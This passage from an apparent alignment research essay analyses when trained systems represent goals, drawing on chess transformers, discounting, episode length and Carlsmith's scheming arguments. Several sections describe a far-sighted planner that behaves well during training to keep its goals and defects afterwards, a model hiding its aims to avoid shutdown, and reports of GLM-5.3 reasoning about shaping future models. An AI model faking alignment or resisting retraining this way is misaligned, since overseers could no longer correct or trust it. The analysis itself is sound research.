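This gives t as about 2.04 seconds, so the missile should aim 204 metres to the side of the target's present position. If the target speeds up to 200 metres per second, the same calculation gives 436 metres. The missile predicts an outcome and adjusts its aim accordingly, but it never compares alternatives, so it has no goal on the search view.

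Suppose an engineer replaces the formula with a program that tries a thousand aiming points and keeps the one with the smallest predicted miss. The missile flies almost exactly as before, but according to the search view, it has gained a goal. I find this hard to accept, at least if we attribute goals in order to predict behaviour.

It is also unclear what counts as search. The post *Searching for Search* (2022) says that "we don't even know what 'search' is". In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), the alignment researcher johnswentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan. A commenter objected that this definition might include inverting a matrix to solve a set of equations, and preferred to reserve the word "search" for algorithms that weigh proposals. It is similarly unclear whether the missile's formula counts as search.

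### Four test cases

The table shows whether each view attributes a goal in four cases:

| Case | Search view | Prediction view | Guidance view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A searcher with a fixed score, such as PlaNet | Yes | Yes, if the score represents outcomes | Yes |
| A network that has absorbed the results of search | Only if it also searches | Only if it chooses by predicted outcome | Only if an internal standard guides it |
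| A controller that reacts to an error, such as a thermostat | No | No | Yes |
| An evaluator whose output nothing uses | No | No | No |

None of the three views counts an unused evaluator, such as a critic saved to disk, as a represented goal. They also mostly agree about searchers, but the hospital planner from *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* is a difficult case for the search view. The planner meets that view's definition, but with enough samples it exploits flaws in its classifier instead of avoiding lawsuits. The prediction view fits this behavior better, because on that view the planner aims to avoid lawsuits only to the extent that the classifier predicts them.

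Absorbed search is the hardest case. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, had Stockfish score every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. They then trained transformers on the resulting 15.3 billion scores. The largest, with 270 million weights, earned a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, without any tree search. The researchers also trained smaller networks on Stockfish's judgements in three ways:

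| What the network learned to predict | How it picks a move | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| The score of each move | Plays the move with the highest score | 83.3% |
| The score of each position | Tries every move and plays the one that leaves the opponent worst off | 77.5% |
| Stockfish's chosen move | Plays the most probable move | 65.7% |

The network that scores moves did best largely because it had more data, since each position provides only one position score but about thirty move scores.

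Ruoss and colleagues say that none of these players uses explicit search. Yet the two that predict scores go through every legal move and choose the one with the best predicted score, which fits the definition of an optimizer, though they search only one move deep. The network that predicts Stockfish's choice doesn't do this. It may represent somewhere in its layers who is winning, or it may have learned only which moves Stockfish tends to pick. Its play can't show which is true because, as Rajcic and Søgaard point out, when a model of a goal-directed agent fits a system's behaviour, this shows only that the model suits the system.

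### The cost of separate goal machinery

Trained networks will seldom have separate goals and planners if these require too many computational resources. Belrose and Pope take this argument from Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), which describes an ideal agent with a world model, a planner and a reward function that an engineer could each replace independently. Such an agent has to plan again at every step and keep information that is useless for its present goal in case a later goal needs it. Storing the results of planning in a policy or value function takes far fewer resources, although a policy learned for one reward may do badly under another.

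Millidge's conclusion is milder than Belrose and Pope's use of it suggests. He puts full separation at one end of a trade-off, with humans and powerful networks at various points along it. Value functions are among the alternatives he describes that need less computation. His argument therefore counts against a goal slot but gives a reason to expect cached evaluators.

### The compression reply

Search can also save space. Listing every turn in a long maze takes many words, whereas a rule for finding a way through any maze is short. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training tends to favour compact solutions, so it might produce the general rule even if the network only trains on one maze.

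johnswentworth adds that search can reuse itself. A procedure that finds a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can first find one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, as long as it accepts a new destination each time. Many rules of thumb also work for a wide range of goals. A busy person does well to look for a free slot in the calendar first, whether planning a shopping trip or a holiday. A compact search procedure plus a few such rules could replace a great many stored responses.

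Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when this pays. Training supplies P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. The environment contains N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. If training spends f(x) bits on building a search that contributes x bits whenever it runs, each situation gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose a system has P bits of capacity to divide evenly among N situations. If it only stores responses, each situation gets P/N bits. If it instead uses f(x) of those bits to build a search that contributes x bits in every situation, each gets (P − f(x))/N + x bits, which is more than P/N when N is larger than f(x)/x. For example, let P be 1,000, and suppose a search that contributes 10 bits takes 200 bits to build. With 10 situations, each gets 100 bits without search and 90 with it. With 100 situations,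 each gets 10 bits without search and 18 with it.

Real situations usually have a lot in common, so stored responses can cover more of them than the model implies. Almost every chess game reaches positions no one has played before, and the transformers trained on Stockfish's scores handle most of them well. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought that a simple network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. That now looks too strong, because those transformers play very well without an explicit tree search, and even in Leela the evidence is for look-ahead rather than search. The transformers still depended on search during training, because Stockfish had to search to produce the scores.

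In the discussion of johnswentworth's post, Ivan Vendrov raised a different objection, that training usually favours small weights, which isn't the same as favouring short descriptions. Vendrov argued that if compact solutions left most weights free to vary, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 ten- or a hundredfold, but at the time they managed about a factor of two. Another commenter replied that the two kinds of simplicity may be nearly equivalent, and that a factor of two is already a lot. The point about reusable rules of thumb nonetheless persuaded Vendrov that search was more likely.

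Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on length to favour search and a penalty on computing time to favour stored responses. Even if a model does learn to search, finding the search procedure may not reveal a hidden goal. A reusable procedure accepts whatever goal it is given, and most of those will be subgoals such as reaching Sacramento. A researcher who found the procedure would still have to find out where its goals come from.

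### What search adds

Search should help a system find new means to the same end and adjust when circumstances change. Ruoss and colleagues describe a problem with a chess network that plays without search. In one game, it could force checkmate in three moves or in five. Stockfish's scores for both lines rounded to a 100% chance of winning, so the network had no basis for choosing the faster one. It also had no memory of its earlier moves, so it could switch between winning plans until it drew or even lost. To address this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move whenever the network's top five moves all scored above 99%.

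A score that penalized delay might have fixed much of this without any search. If each move of delay had lowered the score by 1%, mate in three would have scored about 97% and mate in five about 95%, and the network could have learned to prefer the faster mate.

Other systems adjust without searching. The missile recalculates when its target speeds up, and an agent with a successor representation switches levers as soon as it learns that the pellets are worthless. A commenter on *On Goal-Models* cites decision transformers, which learn to predict recorded play. Given the information that the player eventually wins, such a network predicts the moves a winner would make. It has no reward function and doesn't compare options. It still plays decently, but it doesn't reliably pick the move most likely to win.

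Search does not guarantee flexibility either. In the tests of changed rewards, one of the grid programs looked a step ahead and still headed for the old goal because its stored values were outdated. Flexibility seems to depend more on accurate predictions of outcomes than on comparing many options. Search probably matters most when the best plan is unlike anything that training rewarded, since stored responses are then of little use.

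A theorem supports the emphasis on prediction. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must encode a model of how its environment responds to actions. They recover this model by giving the agent choices between two goals. For example, suppose a machine works on 70% of attempts, and an agent can aim either for at most k successes in ten attempts or for more than k. A perfect agent aims for more than k when k is 6 and for at most k when k is 7, so an observer can infer from its choices that the chance of success is about 0.7.

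If the true probability of some result is P, the error in the recovered figure is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the largest number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For a P of 0.5 and an agent that never falls short of the best, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.05 when n is 201. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no such model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent can observe only in part.

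Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses that model to plan. A very capable agent must contain the information that a search would use, but it could have built that information into fast responses that need no search. The agents in the theorem are also given their goals, so the result doesn't show that they have goals of their own.

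The guidance view's requirements are too weak to address the worry about scheming. A schemer behaves well as part of a plan, so it must at least predict what its good behaviour will lead to. Demski suggests that a powerful controller without search could be severely misaligned, but not through an explicitly planned treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. This seems right if the system has to invent the plan, but a language model might copy one from its training text, which contains many stories about treacherous machines.

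### Search in visible reasoning

A language model that reasons step by step can search in the text it writes. When asked to plan a trip, it might write that the 9:10 train arrives too late, that the coach takes all day and that the 8:40 train is expensive but arrives in time, and then choose the 8:40. The text contains several options and reasons for ranking them. If the ranking determines the choice, this is search even on a strict definition.

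Sometimes a model's written reasons don't determine its choice. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which the right answer to every example question in the prompt was "A". The models picked up the pattern and favoured "A" on new questions, but gave plausible reasons that never mentioned the pattern. To check the trip planner, one could edit its reasoning to say that the 9:10 arrives in time and is cheap. If the model still chose the 8:40, the written comparison probably didn't determine its choice.

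The score is partly in the text and partly in the activations. Backtracking in response to a low reading on the value axis resembles control, because the model follows one line of thought and corrects it when it seems to be going badly. Backtracking becomes selection when the model writes out several approaches and returns to the best one.

Writing out reasoning also makes search easier to learn. A transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to compute each word, and Vendrov thought that only recurrent networks would benefit from a search that reuses itself. Hubinger and colleagues expected search to be more likely in systems that can store intermediate results. A model that reads back its own reasoning can store these results as text, so the compression argument seems stronger for reasoning models than for a single pass through a network.

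In most of these searches the prompt supplies the standard, as it does for the value axis, but prompts often leave part of it unspecified. If the user doesn't say whether money or time matters more, the model has to weigh them itself. A model that consistently favoured one of them, and changed which option it chose when researchers edited the relevant facts in its reasoning, would be searching with a standard it learned in training.

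## How discounting and episode length limit a goal's reach

A trip planner that has learned to weigh money against time has a standard that covers one trip, but a schemer's standard has to extend past the end of the training episode. Training usually fits an evaluator to rewards over a limited period. If the same limit applied to every goal the evaluator represents, a system that acted on its evaluations couldn't scheme.

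### The effective horizon

A discount factor γ multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ. An endless series of rewards of 1, one at each step, is then worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

This number is the effective horizon, and it gives a rough idea of how many steps ahead the return covers.

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | 500 steps away | 5,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
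| 0.97 | 33 steps | 5% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 37% | 0.7% | Almost 0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |

Discounting reduces the weight of later rewards gradually, with no sharp cutoff at the horizon. With γ at 0.99, a reward 500 steps away still outweighs an immediate one if it is more than about 152 times as large.

How long a step lasts depends on the task. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, for which a million steps take about two hours. A horizon of 100 steps lasts less than a second for Hopper, but it could be a day's work for an agent that takes one step each time it runs a program.

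### Where the episode ends

Episode length seems to set a firmer limit than discounting does. At most steps, the critic's training target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, r + γV(s′). At the last step, the target is r alone, so anything that happens afterwards counts as 0.

But episodes end for different reasons. Checkmate ends a chess game, whereas Hopper's episode may end only because the engineers want to restart it from another position. Pardo and colleagues argue that in the second case the target should still include γV(s′), as if the task continued. The choice makes a large difference. Suppose a robot earns 1 at every step, γ is 0.99, and the engineers stop each episode after 200 steps:

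| Steps left | Value if the time limit is a true ending | Value if it is only an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.6 | 100 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 |

When Pardo and colleagues treated the time limit as a true ending and gave Hopper the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This gained some distance, and the fall that followed did not reduce its reward. A Hopper trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps when they instead treated the limit as an interruption.

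The second Hopper never trained past step 200 of an episode. However, its state at step 200 resembles states from early in other episodes, whose values the critic had already learned. An evaluator can therefore learn to account for rewards that would come after the end of any episode it trained on.

A critic that estimates what would follow a time limit complicates the definition of an episode. Carlsmith defines the "incentivized episode" as the period over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. Only consequences that actually happen and then affect the updates count, so the definition excludes those that a supervisor or critic merely predicts. By this definition, the Hopper agent's episodes lasted 200 steps, yet it learned behaviour that works for far longer.

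### Episodes for language-model agents

Discounting does little to limit the reach of goals in language models trained with GRPO, because GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which amounts to a discount factor (γ) of 1. Even slight discounting per token would make long tasks hard to learn. With γ at 0.9999, a reward 100,000 tokens away would keep less than 0.005% of its weight.

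The length of the attempt is then the main limit, and developers are training models on long attempts. *GLM-5* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from "diverse, long-horizon interactions". The newsletter item *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that training for the later model GLM-5.3 used one attempt at a time and split long records into compacted segments. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes a test on long software tasks with a million-token context window.

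Splitting the record of an attempt into segments doesn't necessarily shorten the episode. If the final result affects the updates for every segment, the episode is still the whole attempt. Carlsmith similarly warns against assuming that each predicted token is a separate episode in ordinary text prediction, because training also rewards a language model for computing things early that help it predict later tokens.

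Carlsmith thinks training on shorter tasks may reduce the risk of scheming, but people want AIs that can do long ones. If an episode lasts a month, a model that cares only about its reward in that episode has a reason to seize control of the reward process if doing so would increase that reward before the month ends. It might also hide its aims to avoid being shut down halfway through. Developers could also extend the episode by accident. If they sometimes change old rewards, a model might learn to care that nobody ever edits its reward in the database, which would give it a goal with no time limit.

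Tasks that take a year are too slow to train on directly. A supervisor could instead reward each short piece of work according to how much it seems likely to help over the year. If this works, the developers will have deliberately given the model a goal that extends beyond the episode, but the model may instead just learn to impress the supervisor.

### From a limited target to a limited goal

A critic's target normally includes nothing from after an episode truly ends. One could argue that the critic's standard must also stop there, so a system acting on it has no reason to seek power afterwards. Carlsmith accepts part of this argument, agreeing that training doesn't directly pressure a model to care about what happens after the episode, and that it penalises a model for giving up reward within the episode for something later.

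The step from the target to the standard is weak. The target limits what training rewards, but standards with a longer reach can fit the same rewards, just as the CoinRun critic fitted its rewards by responding to the wall instead of the coin.

Carlsmith's example is a model trained to collect gold coins in ten-minute episodes. It might learn to want coins within the ten minutes or over all time. Suppose digging by hand yields one coin a minute, while a machine yields three a minute once built. If the machine takes three minutes to build, it produces 21 coins by the end of the episode, against 10 from digging, so a model with either goal builds it. If the machine takes nine minutes to build, it produces only 3 coins before the episode ends. A model that wants coins over all time builds it anyway, and training penalises the choice.

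Training can therefore distinguish the two goals only if it includes something like the slow machine. Carlsmith suggests adding such choices before the model understands that it is in training. Once it understands, it might dig by hand just to stop training from changing its goal.

Pardo and colleagues give a small example of an evaluator whose values reached further than its episodes. They trained an agent on a grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move carried a penalty of 1. Each episode ended after at most three steps, and they treated this cutoff as a true ending. The agent couldn't tell how many steps were left. It learned a value of 49 for a square next to the large reward. Each extra move away multiplies the value by 0.66, because the episode continues only two-thirds of the time and γ is 0.99, and then subtracts the penalty of 1. This gives about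 31 at two moves, 20 at three and 12 at four.

An agent four moves away can never reach the reward within an episode, so the correct score there is 0, which it gets by standing still. The learned score was too high because value had spread from squares closer to the reward, and the agent set off towards goals it had no time to reach. An agent that knew the remaining time learned to stay put. The mistake extends the evaluator's reach by only a few squares, and methods that learn from complete returns don't spread value this way. Still, an evaluator that doesn't represent the remaining time can't account for when the episode will end.

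The Sokoban network's path channels also did not account for the penalty for each step, so an evaluator inside a policy may factor in time quite differently than the training objective does.

Ngo and colleagues expect goals to generalise to longer periods, partly because a goal with fewer restrictions may be simpler to represent, as "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions up to a particular time step". They note that InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French, and that language models trained on short versions of a problem can often solve longer ones. Similarly, people evolved to seek approval from those around them but also seek it from later generations.

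However, a goal with no time limit doesn't have to concern the distant future. Carlsmith points out that a model might care whether its reply is honest without caring what the reply causes. How the model measures time also matters. A model that has learned to finish tasks within 100 clicks might take a few minutes in a simulation but weeks with a user who replies slowly. Carlsmith thinks this makes goals that outlast the episode more likely, since a model would need to think in calendar time to keep its goals within the episode.

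### A short-sighted and a far-sighted planner

Goals that reach further into the future may also survive training better. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy that plans using its own reward function, R, which favours action A, while training rewards action B. A short-sighted planner takes A, so training changes it until it takes B. A far-sighted planner that understands its situation takes B throughout training to keep training from changing R, then takes A afterwards.

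How far ahead it must look depends on how long training lasts. Suppose R gives 1 for each step of A and 0 for each step of B. If the policy takes A immediately, it gets ten steps of A before training removes the preference. If it waits until training ends, it can take A for ever. Waiting through T steps is better if

γᵀ/(1 − γ) > (1 − γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ)

| The planner's γ | Value of taking A now | Value of waiting 100 steps | Longest wait worth making |
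|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 8.8 | 1.6 | 43 steps |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 36.6 | 233 steps |
| 0.999 | 10.0 | 904.8 | About 4,600 steps |

The discount in this table is the one the policy uses in its own planning, which a developer doesn't directly control by setting a low γ in the training code. The table is also based on the assumption that good behaviour protects R. Carlsmith doubts that it would do so reliably, because training may keep altering a model's goals even while the model performs well.

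Training might also lengthen a goal's reach because the resulting scheming earns more reward, but this is difficult because training changes a network in small steps, each of which has to increase reward. In the example with 100 steps of training, the policy starts to wait only when γ rises above about 0.982, a horizon of 56 steps. Lengthening its horizon from 33 steps to 50 does not change its behavior, so training has no improvement to reinforce.

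Carlsmith makes the same point with the example of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family. No tiny change to the man's synapses would make him devoted to the distant future. But a network may have many drives at once, and if one already leads to a little scheming, training could gradually strengthen it.

### Incentives that cross episodes

Some training methods also reinforce behaviour that brings reward only in later episodes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past self. In Carlsmith's simplified version, the agent can each day either take a reward of 1 or give 10 to the next day's agent. Each day is an episode and γ is 0, so the agent should always take the 1.

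Agents trained with a standard policy-gradient method learned to take, but in results that Carlsmith reproduces, two of five Q-learning agents ended up giving almost 90% of the time. Q-learning can produce this result because it stores one score for each action, and the agent has no information about whether the previous day's agent gave. Taking always earns 1 more than giving on the same day. But if giving comes in streaks, the agent usually gives on days when it has just received 10 from the previous day's giving, so giving can end up with the higher score.

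Suppose it received 10 on 95% of the days when it gave and on 50% of the days when it took. The average reward is then 9.5 for giving and 6 for taking, so giving looks better.

Population-based training can have the same effect. This method trains several agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents that gave earlier have more reward now, so the method tends to copy them. Krueger and colleagues prevented this in simple tests by constantly moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that each gift went to an agent other than the giver. The remedy did not work in a simulation of news recommendation.

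A misleading average was enough to produce the Q-learning agents' behaviour, so they didn't need to plan for the next day. The experiments show that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but they don't show that a network can represent a distant goal. Developers also add a layer of selection when they keep the training methods and models that do best over time, though Carlsmith expects this selection to be weak compared with ordinary training.

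### A model that considers its successors

Højmark and Newman (2026) provide more direct evidence about current models in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a post from the safety organisation Apollo Research. While reading records of standard tests, they noticed that GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned about how its actions would affect future models. For example, it considered that training might reinforce its misbehaviour and make it more likely later. The tests didn't mention training or future models, and the researchers hadn't tried to prompt such reasoning.

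This is evidence against the idea that training on separate attempts keeps a model's reasoning within one attempt, but it is weaker evidence of a goal. GLM-5.3 seemed to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could protect bad goals, since a model that fakes good behaviour to avoid being changed has to think about how training would change it.

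The researchers' best guess is that the reasoning grew out of reward-seeking and "metagaming" during reinforcement learning. A metagaming model reasons about the test it may be in and which answer the test rewards. OpenAI observed elaborate metagaming by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, sometimes so hard to follow that researchers couldn't tell whether the model believed it was in training. If the guess is right, training on rewards within each attempt led the model to reason about what happens after the attempt ends.

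The written reasoning might still have little effect on what the model does. The forum post *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* argues that recent incidents suggest agents can know the consequences of an action without letting that knowledge guide their choice. Researchers could check this with the test suggested for the trip planner, by editing GLM-5.3's reasoning to say that nobody will train on this attempt. If the model's choice changed, the expected effect on future models was probably influencing that choice.

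### What an evaluator would need

To support scheming, an evaluator would need scores that depend on what happens after the episode. It would have to score a future in which training has changed the system's goals lower than one in which the goals survive and the system has power to pursue them. The scores would also have to influence which plan the system carries out.

| Evaluator | Reaches beyond the episode | Depends on the system's own future | Influences plans |
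|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's v | No, it covers one game | No, it scores only chess positions | Yes, through the search |
| CoinRun critic | No sign of it | No sign of it | Not after training |
| Value axis in Qwen3-8B | Not tested | Not tested | It affects backtracking |
| Preference vector in Gemma | Not tested | Not tested | It affects the choice of task |

GLM-5.3's reasoning is about both later events and the model's own future, but it doesn't show that the model has an internal evaluator. A single component wouldn't need to have all three properties, since a value function could score plans using a world model's predictions about training.

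Researchers could test how far into the future the preference vector applies by describing the same outcome at different dates: during the conversation, a day after it ends, and a year later. If the score drops sharply when the conversation ends, the vector probably covers only the conversation. A steady decline would suggest a discount, although a penalty for each day of waiting could look the same. If the score hardly changes, the vector may have no time limit, or it may respond only to the kind of outcome and not its date. Steering could help distinguish these last two possibilities. If raising the score of the outcome a year away made Gemma give up an immediate outcome it would otherwise choose, the vector would be influencing a choice about the future.

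Researchers could test whether the score depends on the model's own future by keeping the outcome and date fixed and varying whether developers retrain the model's preferences first. A lower score for retraining would show scheming only if the model also behaved better when it believed that good behaviour would prevent the retraining. Otherwise, the model might just dislike retraining as it might dislike a dull task.
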